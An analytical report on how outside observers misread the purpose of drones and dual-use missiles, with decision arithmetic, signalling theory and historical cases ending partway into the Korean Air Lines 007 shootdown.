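# Ambiguity about the purpose of autonomous systems and inadvertent escalation

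## What outside observers can and cannot tell about an uncrewed system

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, vessel, vehicle or spacecraft with nobody aboard. Armed forces use such systems for surveillance, supply, strikes and electronic warfare, according to Annett, Bitterman and Giordano in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (2026), and one machine can often do several of these jobs. An observer in another country may therefore see the machine clearly and still be unable to tell whether it is there to watch, carry supplies or attack. Scholars of international security ask whether this ambiguity of purpose can help push two states in a crisis into a conflict that neither wants. Their ideas about how conflicts grow date mostly from the Cold War, while the research on uncrewed aircraft, or drones, is much more recent.

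### What the sensors give

Suppose a radar operator on a disputed coast detects an aircraft 60 kilometres away, approaching at 300 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would reach the coast in twelve minutes. A patrol plane's camera shows that it is an MQ-9 Reaper, a large American propeller aircraft that a crew normally flies from the continental United States over a long-distance data link.

Identifying an uncrewed aircraft's type is not enough to establish its purpose. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), the current official fact sheet, lists missions including reconnaissance, search and rescue, convoy protection and precision strike, with border surveillance and disaster relief further down. Official pages also differ on the order of priority. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) put attacks on targets first and intelligence collection second. The 132d Wing's *Fact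 Sheet Search*, from an Air National Guard unit, reverses that order. A foreign radar crew therefore cannot assume a "normal" use for the aircraft.

Radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return, and a series of echoes gives course and speed. The strength of the echo gives a rough idea of size, although shape, material and viewing angle can distort the estimate. Cameras show the aircraft's outline and, at close range in good light, anything carried under its wings. Radio receivers may pick up an onboard radar or data link and match it to a known type. However, encryption hides what passes over the link, and a narrow beam pointed up at a satellite leaves little signal for a receiver on the ground to detect.

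The external stores (the bombs, missiles, fuel tanks or sensor pods under the wings) are probably the best physical evidence of an aircraft's purpose, but they are weak evidence. Missiles on a Reaper show that it can strike, but not that anyone has ordered it to, because Reapers also carry weapons on patrols that end without a shot. An unarmed Reaper may also be helping with an attack. One mission on the Air Force's list is "buddy-lase", in which the Reaper marks a target with its laser so that another aircraft can hit it. The laser shares a sensor system with the cameras, so an unarmed Reaper filming a harbour looks much like one guiding another aircraft's bomb into it.

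Radar cannot detect an uncrewed aircraft's internal payload, software or orders. Its flight path helps a little in judging its purpose, since flying straight at a naval base looks more threatening than circling slowly offshore, but a reconnaissance crew may also want to take the direct route.

Design choices make an uncrewed aircraft's purpose even harder to judge from outside. Manufacturers sell the same airframe in armed and unarmed versions, and crews can swap a camera for a jammer or an explosive charge between flights, so an identification made one day may be wrong the next. Russia's Gerbera drone, for example, can fly as a decoy, a scout or a carrier of a small warhead. Loitering munitions, uncrewed aircraft that circle while searching for a target and destroy themselves in the attack, are harder still to identify. Until the final dive they are conducting surveillance, and the warhead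 sits inside the body, where a camera cannot see it.

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether an uncrewed aircraft is armed, and when in doubt they may assume the worst, according to *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, a 2018 study by Woodhams and Borrie for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

Our operator knows neither the system's purpose nor who owns it. Several countries fly the same models, so in a war with many parties, knowing the model may do little to identify the sender. Woodhams and Borrie warn that ground forces in such wars could blame a strike on a party that had no part in it. When drones attacked Russia's Khmeimim air base in Syria in 2018, their purpose was clear, but who was behind them was disputed. Russian officials suggested that the United States had supported the attack, and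 Russia used it to justify retaliation against armed groups in Idlib.

The operator may also wonder whether anyone meant the aircraft to be there. Uncrewed aircraft fail often enough to make a malfunction believable. Woodhams and Borrie cite records of more than 400 crashes of large American military drones between 2001 and 2016. Such failures make both honest and false reports of a malfunction plausible, so they expect that some states may one day deliberately send armed aircraft across a boundary and call it an error.

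The last question is what kind of warhead the system carries. This matters most for missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The Atlantic Council (2021) notes that an enemy cannot be certain that such a weapon is not nuclear.

Keeping the four questions separate matters because answering one may not answer the others. A government can truthfully admit that the aircraft is its own without the neighbour knowing whether it came to photograph or to bomb.

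Autonomy does not make all four harder to the same degree. An autonomous system carries out at least part of its task without a person directing each step. Annett and colleagues distinguish autonomous systems from automatic ones, which give a fixed response to a defined trigger, and remote ones, which a human operator controls. They note that a single craft can mix all three. The Reaper is a modest example. Its crew flies it remotely, but if the link drops, it can fly itself to a preprogrammed area and wait there (Bentley, 2022, *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*). On the coastal radar, this would look like a deliberate change of course, even though nobody chose the turn at that moment.

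Above all, autonomy makes it harder for outside observers to tell whether someone ordered a system's behaviour. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, gives the example of an autonomous system that fires on another country's troops. Those troops' government must decide whether the other side's leaders were sending a signal or the firing was an accident. A third possibility is that the system followed its programming correctly but did something no commander would have wanted in that situation. In that case, both an apology for a malfunction and a charge of aggression would be false.

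CNAS points out that this problem predates autonomous systems, since governments have never been sure that an enemy's local commander was acting on orders from the capital. But an autonomous system may have no radio link, so its owner can neither question it nor call it back. Autonomy also makes a weapon's purpose somewhat harder to judge, because more of what it can do depends on its code and less on its shape. CNAS allows that the opposite could happen too, with better machine analysis of intelligence making rivals' forces easier to understand. Ownership becomes harder to establish, mainly because there is less radio traffic to trace. Autonomy hardly affects whether observers can tell if a weapon is nuclear, since it makes the warhead no easier or harder to see.

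Removing the crew deprives observers of some evidence about intent, even when the software is simple. When a fighter intercepts a crewed aircraft, its pilot can fly alongside, rock the wings, call on the emergency frequency and watch how the other crew reacts. They may answer, turn away or look confused, and each reaction is evidence about intent. Woodhams and Borrie observe that armed drones respond less readily to radio calls and pilots' signals, which removes chances to defuse encounters over contested territory. A remote crew may be able to talk through a radio relay on the aircraft, but only while the link works. An uncrewed aircraft's silence may therefore reveal nothing about intent, even where the same silence from a crewed aircraft would be suspicious.

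### Kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph written for the US Air Force, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Much of this literature borrows that definition. The monograph also sorts escalation by how it comes about.

In deliberate escalation, a government knows that a step will raise the stakes and takes it anyway, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the government responsible does not expect the other side to see that act as crossing a threshold. In 1950, China intervened in Korea after United Nations forces drove into the North, a possibility American officials had considered and dismissed. Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody ordered. On 24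 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation require different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they cannot stop a government from crossing a threshold it does not know exists. RAND recommends making thresholds clear on all sides to prevent this inadvertent escalation. It recommends training, discipline and good rules of engagement to guard against accidents.

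A misread drone does not fit neatly into this scheme. RAND counts an attack on a misidentified target as accidental, yet an operator who fires on a survey aircraft, believing it is about to bomb, intends to fire. RAND concedes that real events mix the types. It seems most useful to ask what each person who acted expected. A government that sends a reconnaissance flight it thinks is harmless can escalate inadvertently, and so can a defender who shoots the aircraft down and thinks that a minor matter. If the aircraft crossed the border only because its link failed, the episode also began by accident.

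"Inadvertent escalation" also has a common, narrower meaning. Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) used the term for conventional military operations that create pressure for nuclear escalation as a natural by-product of fighting, without anyone wanting that result. It considered a war in Europe in the 1980s. NATO would have had ordinary military reasons to attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt submarines in the Arctic. But Moscow relied on those radars for warning, and some of those submarines carried the missiles it would need to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Soviet leaders might have concluded that a disarming strike was coming and used nuclear weapons while they still could. Most drone incidents create no such pressure and count as inadvertent only in RAND's broader sense. Posen's meaning applies when an uncrewed system comes near the forces or sensors that a nuclear state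 needs in order to retaliate.

His argument rests on crisis stability, which means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Fink (2019), in *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, defines it slightly more broadly, as the absence of incentives to pre-empt or escalate, while Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, limits it to the nuclear case. The idea grew out of American fears of surprise attack in the 1950s. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), the economist Thomas Schelling recalls that the word "stable" came from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance. Nuclear forces that could not survive a first strike made the balance unstable, because each side had reason to fire them before losing them.

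One reconnaissance drone does not upset such a balance, but it could matter at the margin if a defender who cannot tell a scout from the first wave of an attack comes to believe that waiting is the dangerous choice. Autonomous weapons may strengthen that belief. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) argues that a state facing weapons able to decide at machine speed would have less time to think and more reason to strike first.

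### From ambiguity to counter-response

For ambiguity about an autonomous system's purpose to cause inadvertent escalation, an observer must be unable to tell what the system is for, assume the worst, and respond with force, and that force must provoke a counter-response from an owner who had not intended to attack. None of these steps is automatic.

One reason observers may assume the worst purpose for an uncrewed system, rather than the most likely one, is the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety can make others less safe. Johnson (2021) draws on this tradition in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, arguing that fear grows when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and that states then tend to assume the worst and take countermeasures.

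Simple arithmetic gives another answer. Let *p* be the chance that the aircraft is attacking, *H* the harm if an attack gets through, and *C* the cost of destroying a harmless aircraft. Assume that shooting stops the attack. Firing is then the better bet whenever *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a successful attack by an uncrewed aircraft would be nine times as bad as mistakenly shooting the aircraft down, the defender should fire once the chance of attack passes 10 per cent. Mistakenly shooting down a crewed aircraft is much worse because it kills people. If that mistake would be as bad as a successful attack, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Removing the crew therefore reduces the evidence a defender needs before shooting, even if nothing else about the encounter changes.

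The same low cost could also prevent further escalation, if the owner too regards the loss as only one of hardware and does not respond. Woodhams and Borrie doubt that the two sides will reliably agree on this. The state that sends an uncrewed aircraft may see the flight as a smaller step than a crewed one, while the state it flies over does not. The defending state may also see shooting the aircraft down as a small step when the owner does not. Researchers at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) add that once a crisis has begun, escalation easily leads to more escalation, because not losing becomes a goal in its own right.

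Two drone incursions in the Woodhams and Borrie study had very different outcomes. In December 2017 an unarmed Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China near Sikkim. China's army protested that India had "invaded" its airspace, India blamed a technical failure, and diplomats settled the matter. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace and bombed the Iranian assets in Syria that it held responsible. It lost an F-16 during the raid, apparently to a Syrian missile. Both sides used force in the second case, but it is poor evidence that ambiguity about a drone's purpose leads to the use of force, since Israel may well have responded to the incursion itself, whatever it thought the drone was for.

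Woodhams and Borrie also found that, up to 2018, few states had retaliated drastically for drone incursions beyond destroying or disrupting the aircraft, though most of those aircraft were unarmed. An essay from the MIT Center for International Studies argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorization. This is a serious objection to the idea that a war could start by itself, but a weaker objection to the chain of events described here, in which leaders may authorize every shot and still be wrong about what the first aircraft was doing.

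## What signalling theory says about showing a harmless purpose

A state that sends out a harmless drone could prevent a mistaken shot by convincing the defender that the drone is harmless. But a state sending a drone to attack would also want the defender to believe its drone is harmless. Signalling theory, which began in economics and spread to international relations, studies how to convey the truth to someone who has good reason to suspect a lie. Much of the work in international relations concerns threats, and the results are rather discouraging when the theory is applied to harmless purposes.

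### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished in 1970 between signals and indices. A signal, such as a white flag or a radio code, means whatever people have agreed it means, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest person. An index is evidence that observers believe to be inseparable from the fact it indicates, and therefore hard to fake. For example, a green wing light agreed to mean "unarmed" is a signal, while an airframe too weak to lift a bomb is an index.

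*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020), a study of weapons that may carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, describes how an index settled a dispute over Soviet-built MiG-23 aircraft in Cuba. In 1978, American surveillance flights could not establish whether the aircraft were a conventional-only export model or a similar model with a nuclear role, partly because the two differed in engine parts and weapon fittings that aerial photographs did not show. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance complained to the Soviet ambassador that November. The following February, the magazine of Cuba's armed forces printed high-quality photographs of the aircraft, probably on Soviet instructions, and the CIA concluded that they were the conventional model. The photographs let analysts examine the hardware, which a verbal assurance could not have done. However, the dispute took three months to settle, while a radar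 operator watching an approaching drone has only minutes to assess it.

An index also fails if the observer does not know about it or does not accept it. The United States ended the B-1B bomber's nuclear mission in 1994 and later modified the aircraft so that it could not carry nuclear weapons. When the United States flew B-1Bs near the Korean peninsula in 2017 as a show of conventional strength, North Korea called one exercise a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". Acton is not sure that North Korea believed this, but the modification did not prevent the accusation.

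### Weapons that look defensive

In 1978 Jervis argued that the security dilemma almost disappears when states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Peaceful states could then recognise one another and agree to ban the weapons an attacker needs, and they would see an attack being prepared.

Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent a good deal of time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, because a weapon looks offensive or defensive depending on which end of it one is facing. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that many weapons clearly belong to one category or the other even if some are hard to place. Jervis leaned towards Simon's view. He considered a weapon purely defensive if, like a fort, it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's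 territory. Weapons that move are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles, for example, seem defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. Jervis thought that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

Most military drones do badly on this test. They move, many can cross a border, and the small ones may arrive with little warning. The test also concerns what a weapon can do, while the operator on the coast needs to know what one aircraft is about to do, so the test is more useful for judging a whole fleet than a single flight. A state that bought only short-range unarmed drones would give its neighbours some evidence that its plans are peaceful. Buying armed drones is not necessarily evidence of aggressive plans, since Jervis pointed out that peaceful states may also want offensive weapons, for instance to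 retake lost ground or to help an ally.

Design can sometimes make a purpose visible. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted merchant ships to carry guns only at the stern, so that they could fire on a pursuer but not start a fight. Anyone with a telescope could have checked where the guns were. The nearest equivalent for a drone would be an airframe with no wing attachments and no room inside for a weapon. Such a drone would be hard to build, because an aircraft that can lift a 20-kilogram camera can also lift 20 kilograms of explosive.

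### Costly signals

The owner's behaviour might reveal a system's purpose when the hardware does not. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997), the standard account, describes two ways for leaders to make a signal believable. They can sink costs by spending money up front that they won't recover whatever happens later, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by doing something that harms them only if they go back on their word. Fearon's main example is a public threat that voters would punish a leader for abandoning. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

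Both methods work by deterring imitators. Theorists call an outcome "separating" when honest and dishonest senders behave differently, so the observer can tell them apart. In a "pooling" outcome, all senders behave alike and the observer learns nothing. There are also mixed outcomes in which some dishonest senders imitate the honest ones.

A harmless purpose is harder to signal credibly than a threat. Suppose that being left alone is worth 2 to the owner of a survey drone, which can then finish its survey, and 100 to the owner of an attack drone, which can then hit its target. Charging both owners 1 to display a marker would not deter the attacker. Only a charge above 100 would, and any charge above 2 would already deter the surveyor. By contrast, the government that cares most about a disputed island will sacrifice the most to keep it, so a threat that requires a large enough sacrifice deters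 bluffers but not a determined government.

A good signal of harmlessness must therefore require an attacker to give up more than an honest owner would. Staying outside weapons range is one example, because a reconnaissance crew loses some picture quality while an attacker has to give up the attack. But this signal lasts only until the aircraft turns towards the coast.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, similarly concludes that states in general find it harder to show good intentions than to show resolve. One reason is that reassurance usually has drawbacks for honest states too, often making them more vulnerable, so they offer only weak signals that hostile states can copy. Tying hands does not help much, because voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat but are less likely to punish one who breaks a promise of restraint to a rival. Yoder cites experiments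 in which the penalty for breaking such assurances was absent or weaker than the penalty for backing down from threats.

Yoder also argues that a state has a reason to reassure only if the other side would otherwise do something to harm it. The owner of a cheap drone loses little when someone shoots it down, so the owner has little reason to pay for a convincing signal. Yoder adds that an observer may not know which issue a reassuring act concerns. An owner might prove that a drone carries no weapon, but the defender might still worry that it is finding targets for an armed aircraft.

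A record of harmless behaviour can also mislead. Before the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the United States flew small, unescorted groups of B-29 bombers high over Japan, partly, according to Acton, to get the Japanese used to such flights. These flights made the real attack look routine. Similarly, if a defender has watched fifty drones turn back at the same point, the owner may have wanted the defender to expect the next one to do the same.

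Most military moves don't fit neatly into either sunk costs or tied hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops does both, because a state pays for it whether or not war comes, and it improves the state's chances if war does come. Once his model allows for this, bluffing becomes possible after all. Similarly, a state may intend a drone patrol off a coast as a message, but the patrol also puts a useful aircraft in a useful place, and the defender has to consider both.

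Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two types of cost to Fearon's. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, signals were generally more credible than free ones only if their costs were high, but reducible costs helped even when they were low. For drones, a reducible cost might be a deposit with a neutral body, which the owner would forfeit if a marked aircraft attacked. However, Quek measured whether people found signals credible, not whether they were right to, and a government planning a valuable strike would be willing to lose a small deposit.

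### When a marker prevents a shot

A marker is a visible feature, light, broadcast or transponder code meant to show what a system is or does. How much it helps a harmless drone depends mainly on how many attackers copy it, which the firing rule from the previous section, *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*), can quantify.

In this example, which uses invented figures, *H*, the harm from a successful attack, is 100. If the aircraft has a crew and *C*, the harm from shooting it down by mistake, is 60, the defender should fire only when *p*, the chance of attack, is above 37.5 per cent. The threshold drops to 9.1 per cent for an expensive uncrewed aircraft with *C* at 10, and to about 1 per cent for a cheap one with *C* at 1. Only the ratio of *C* to *H* affects the threshold.

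Now suppose that 20 per cent of approaching aircraft are on strike missions, and that 95 per cent of the harmless ones carry an agreed marker. The other 5 per cent lack it because of faulty equipment or careless crews. Out of 1,000 aircraft, 800 are harmless and 760 of those show the marker. If 5 per cent of the 200 attackers copy it, the defender sees 770 marked aircraft, and 10 of them (1.3 per cent) are attackers. The table shows how this percentage changes as more attackers copy the marker.

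| Share of attackers copying the marker | Chance that a marked aircraft is attacking | *C* = 60 | *C* = 10 | *C* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | Hold fire | Hold fire | Fire |
| 50% | 11.6% | Hold fire | Fire | Fire |
| 95% | 20% | Hold fire | Fire | Fire |

Without a marker, the defender would face a 20 per cent chance of attack in every case, and would spare the crewed aircraft and fire on both kinds of drone. So the marker changes the decision in only one of the nine cases, an expensive drone when few attackers cheat. The defender would still fire on the cheapest drones that carry the marker, even when 95 per cent of attackers do not use it.

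The exact limit is easy to derive. Let *m* be the share of harmless aircraft that carry the marker and *q* the share of attackers that copy it. Among marked aircraft, attackers and harmless craft appear in the ratio *pq* to (1 − *p*)*m*. Holding fire is the better choice as long as *pqH* is less than (1 − *p*)*mC*, which means

*q* < *m*(1 − *p*)*C* / (*pH*).

With the figures above, the marker protects an expensive drone as long as fewer than 38 per cent of attackers copy it. For a cheap drone, the limit is 3.8 per cent. The limit also falls as tension rises. If half of all approaching aircraft are attacking, an expensive drone loses its protection once 9.5 per cent of attackers copy the marker. A marker that works in peacetime may therefore fail in the crisis it was designed for.

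Aircraft without the marker become worse off. When 5 per cent of attackers copy it, the unmarked group consists of the other 190 attackers and just 40 harmless aircraft, so the chance that an unmarked aircraft is attacking rises to 83 per cent. That is high enough to justify firing even on a crewed aircraft, which the defender would have spared if there were no marker. People aboard a harmless aircraft might therefore die because its transponder was broken.

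So far *q* has been fixed, but attackers choose whether to copy the marker. If none did, the defender would spare every marked drone, and copying would be worthwhile. If all did, the defender would fire on every marked drone, and copying would be pointless. In a one-off encounter with expensive drones, the two sides settle in between. Attackers copy the marker 38 per cent of the time, which makes firing and holding fire equally good options for the defender. If copying costs *k* and a successful strike is worth *V* to the attacker, the defender spares a share *k*/*V* of marked drones, just enough for attackers to break even on copying. When copying costs one-hundredth of what a strike is worth, the defender fires on 99 out of 100 marked drones, including harmless ones.

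That case is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker never needs the marker again. A state that also flies supply or survey drones under the same marker would put those drones at risk by cheating, which raises *k*. This risk is probably the best hope for a marker that is easy to display, but it deters cheating only if the state expects to need the marker after the attack.

### The value of waiting

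The biggest omission from this calculation is that defenders can often wait before deciding whether to fire. They might send up a fighter to take a closer look, call the aircraft's owner, or watch whether the aircraft turns away.

Suppose a closer look would settle the question, but an attack has a chance *w* of getting through in the meantime. With a 20 per cent chance of attack and *C* at 10, firing at once has an expected loss of 8, because four times out of five the defender destroys something harmless. Waiting has an expected loss of 20*w*, so it is better if *w* is below 40 per cent. For the cheap drone, *w* must be below 4 per cent, because the defender loses so little by destroying it that even a short delay is hard to justify.

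This suggests that a harmless drone may show its purpose better by giving the defender time than by carrying a marker. A route that keeps the aircraft well offshore for twenty minutes lowers *w*, and an attacker who wants surprise cannot easily copy it. But a closer look rarely removes all doubt, because there is no crew to question and a fighter pilot may learn little beyond what the drone is carrying under its wings.

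The calculation also treats *C* as only the price of the lost aircraft, when it should include the expected cost of the owner's response. A 10 per cent chance of retaliation costing 100 adds 10 to *C*. For the cheap drone, this raises the threshold from about 1 per cent to 9.9 per cent. This report later discusses evidence on how often owners retaliate, including Iran's shootdown of an American drone in 2019 and wargames on drone losses. The calculation further assumes that shots always hit and that defenders decide by comparing expected costs, but a frightened crew at a missile battery may miss and may not decide that way.

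### Acton on nuclear and conventional warheads

Acton's study of warhead ambiguity is the closest full analysis of a similar problem. He calls it a false positive when a state mistakes a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, and a false negative when it mistakes a nuclear weapon for a conventional one. He is mainly concerned with the period before launch, when missiles and aircraft may stay in view for hours, days or weeks.

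China's DF-26, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that it began to field in 2016, can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China had previously appeared to keep its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, so knowing a missile's brigade helped to identify its type. Satellite images also show differences between one nuclear version of the older DF-21 and the conventional ones. The DF-26 may remove both clues. A Chinese description advertises the ability to "change the warhead, not the missile", and in 2020 Acton could not yet tell whether China would form separate nuclear and conventional DF-26 brigades or train each brigade for both roles.

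An analyst could still find out what a launcher was carrying by seeing it meet a vehicle that transports nuclear warheads, or by tracking it continuously from the moment it was loaded. Both would be difficult in wartime. A leaked Chinese military textbook from 2004 recommends moving missiles at night, under cloud and in the gaps between satellite passes, and Acton expects China to attack American surveillance systems as well. China would have good military reasons to do all of this even if it did not want to confuse anyone about warheads.

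Errors have happened in both directions. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped two types of coastal cruise missile to Cuba, one conventional and one nuclear, with nearly identical airframes. American analysts correctly identified the conventional type at four sites. The nuclear missiles were still in their crates, and the analysts assumed that they were conventional too. The Americans therefore did not know, when they planned an invasion of Cuba, about some 80 nuclear warheads that Soviet troops might have used against the landing.

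In October 1973, near the end of the war between Israel and a coalition of Arab states, a detector picked up radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter bound for Egypt. American officials suspected that the ship was carrying nuclear warheads. Their suspicion contributed to a worldwide nuclear alert, which the United States also intended as a warning to Moscow against sending troops. The Soviet Union may have responded with a preliminary order to part of its missile force. The detector turned out to be unreliable, and Acton thinks the ship probably never carried warheads.

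Acton finds that when analysts report that they do not know, leaders usually assume the worst. During the Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence never detected a nuclear warhead on the island, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that if there were warheads for the missiles, "you must assume" there were warheads for the aircraft too. President Kennedy doubted that the MiG-21 fighters had them, and he was right. Acton attributes this habit partly to sound military reasoning, since missing a nuclear weapon is much worse than imagining one, and partly to a bias toward giving bad possibilities too much weight. The threshold for firing on a drone is lower for the same military reason, because missing a real threat is much worse than imagining one.

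Acton's argument also complicates the case for waiting, since extra time makes a drone encounter safer only if the defender uses it to learn something. He thinks ambiguity is probably more dangerous before launch than after it because it lasts longer. A president with ten minutes before impact can do almost nothing except launch a nuclear response or hold back. Two weeks would be enough to disperse forces, issue threats or attack a command post, and a president is more likely to choose one of these because they are all less extreme than nuclear war.

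He does not expect governments to give up dual-use weapons, so most of his remedies are modest:

- The United States, China and Russia should agree not to acquire intercontinental missiles whose warheads others cannot identify.
- They should declare each type of missile and aircraft as nuclear, conventional or dual-use, and privately discuss any visible differences in how they build or deploy the two kinds.
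- Military planners should assume that each side may misidentify the other's weapons. Before approving a strike on an ambiguous weapon, leaders should see a formal assessment of the escalation risk, including how confident the analysts are.
- When the United States moves conventional weapons that look nuclear, it should tell the other side so.

The last of these runs into the problem that signalling theory starts from. Acton observes that states move forces to send messages because statements are easy to make, and a government hiding nuclear weapons would give the same assurance as one with nothing to hide. Discussing visible differences is more promising, since it would give the other side something to check. It also carries a risk for honest states, as Yoder's argument would predict. China and Russia may fear that teaching the United States to recognise their nuclear missiles would show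 it which ones to destroy. Acton therefore thinks these talks might need to accompany arms control that makes those missiles less vulnerable.

His planning proposals avoid the difficulty because they require no trust. A commander can allow for misidentification whether or not the enemy cooperates, and an air-defence force could likewise allow for misidentifying drones.

### Whether ambiguity can deter

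There is a serious case for leaving ambiguity in place. Schelling argued that a government that would never deliberately start a war can still use the threat of one by creating a risk that events will slip out of control. Missiles that could be either nuclear or conventional might create that risk. If American commanders cannot tell which of China's DF-26 missiles are nuclear, they may decide not to attack any of them.

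The arithmetic supports this. Suppose the United States gains 10 from destroying a conventional launcher but suffers a loss of 1,000 from hitting a nuclear one by mistake, because of how China might respond. Once there is a 1 per cent chance that the launcher is nuclear, the expected loss from a strike exceeds the expected gain. Acton notes that people also tend to dislike gambles with unknown odds, which may further discourage a strike. However, the experimental evidence is not conclusive, and the effect could vanish if the alternatives, such as relying on missile defences, are just as uncertain.

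But the argument does not apply to most drones. Ambiguity protects the missile because people most fear hitting it by mistake. Defenders of a naval base most fear letting an attacking drone through, so doubt about an approaching drone's purpose makes them more likely to shoot. Its owner could reverse this only by making it dangerous to shoot, for example with a believable threat to retaliate.

Even for nuclear weapons the historical evidence is poor. In the first week of the Cuban crisis, McNamara, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the Air Force all opposed striking the Soviet missiles alone. They wanted to hit the aircraft as well, because these might also deliver nuclear bombs. Uncertainty about the aircraft therefore lengthened the target list. The crated nuclear cruise missiles deterred nobody, because the Americans did not know that there was anything to be uncertain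 about. No strike took place, so the episode is evidence of what advisers recommended, not of what Kennedy would have done.

Nuclear alarms have also tended to provoke more alarms. When the United States put its nuclear forces on alert in 1960, 1962 and 1973, the Soviet Union probably responded in kind or prepared to. A defender of ambiguity could fairly reply that both sides stopped well short of war each time, perhaps because they were frightened. These cases cannot settle the matter, because most nuclear alarms involved real nuclear moves rather than mistaken ones.

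It is unclear whether any major power uses warhead ambiguity this way on purpose. Some American analysts suspect that China does. Chinese experts generally deny it, and the separate brigades support their denial. Two Chinese scholars, Li Bin and Tong Zhao, argue that China did not set out to mix its forces but has come to see that the mixture may be useful and is reluctant to undo it. Acton warns that exploiting the ambiguity could backfire. To keep the United States guessing, China might send out its nuclear missiles along with the conventional ones earlier than it otherwise would, and Washington could read that as preparation for a nuclear attack.

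Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that governments avoid the kind of commitment Schelling described, including deliberate risks of inadvertent escalation, because they want to remain free to stay out of the wrong war. If he is right, few leaders would knowingly rely on an enemy's confusion to protect them. Ambiguous weapons would still be common, because one dual-use missile is much cheaper to develop and maintain than two specialised ones. A single drone that can carry either a camera or a bomb is attractive for the same reason.

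## Aircraft and missiles whose purpose was misread or unclear, 1983 to 2022

The calculations so far assume that the defender has correct figures and thinks clearly. In four real incidents, people had worse figures and little time. Armed forces shot down airliners that they took for military aircraft in 1983 and 1988. A research rocket in 1995 and a stray cruise missile in 2022 alarmed nuclear-armed states, but neither state fired back.

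| Incident | What it was | What the defender suspected | Time available | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Airliner off course | American reconnaissance aircraft | 41 minutes from radar contact near Sakhalin to missile impact | 269 |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Airliner on a scheduled flight | Fighter attacking a warship | 7 minutes from radar contact to the decision to fire | 290 |
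| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Research rocket | Missile from a submarine | Roughly 10 minutes | 0 |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Cruise missile fired by accident | Not publicly known | About 7 minutes from launch to impact | 0 |

### Korean Air Lines 007

Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 with 269 people aboard, left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983 and drifted north of its route. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, completed its inquiry ten years later, after Russia handed over the flight recorders. ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* reported no sign that the crew noticed the error in more than five hours. ICAO concluded that the autopilot was holding a compass heading because the crew had either forgotten to switch it to the navigation system or switched it when the aircraft was already too far from its route for the system to take over.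 *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993) put the aircraft about 580 kilometres off course as it approached the Soviet island of Sakhalin.

Soviet radar measured the aircraft's position, height and speed, none of which showed whether it was an airliner or a large military jet. An RC-135, an American four-engined reconnaissance aircraft, happened to be circling off the Kamchatka peninsula that night. ICAO found that Soviet radar crews plotted the two aircraft as a single track, although they were never less than 139 kilometres apart. The track also resembled those of earlier intruders, so air-defence commanders assumed they were following the RC-135.

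Fighters over Kamchatka failed to reach the aircraft. At 17:27 UTC the commanding general on Sakhalin heard that an RC-135 was approaching, an identification that ICAO describes as still provisional. Radar crews had marked the track "81" over Kamchatka, for one unidentified aircraft, but marked it "91" on Sakhalin, for one military aircraft, although no pilot had seen it in the meantime.

At 18:08 Gennadiy Osipovich, the pilot of a Su-15 fighter, reported seeing the aircraft from about 5 kilometres away, but it was too dark to make out the type. Someone suggested that four condensation trails would mean an RC-135, but a Boeing 747 also has four engines. At 18:12 the fighter sent an electronic challenge in the Soviet military identification system and received no reply, but an airliner could not have replied either. Controllers assumed the aircraft was military and believed it had a cannon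 in its tail, so they had told the fighters not to approach from directly behind. This made it harder to get close enough to identify the aircraft.

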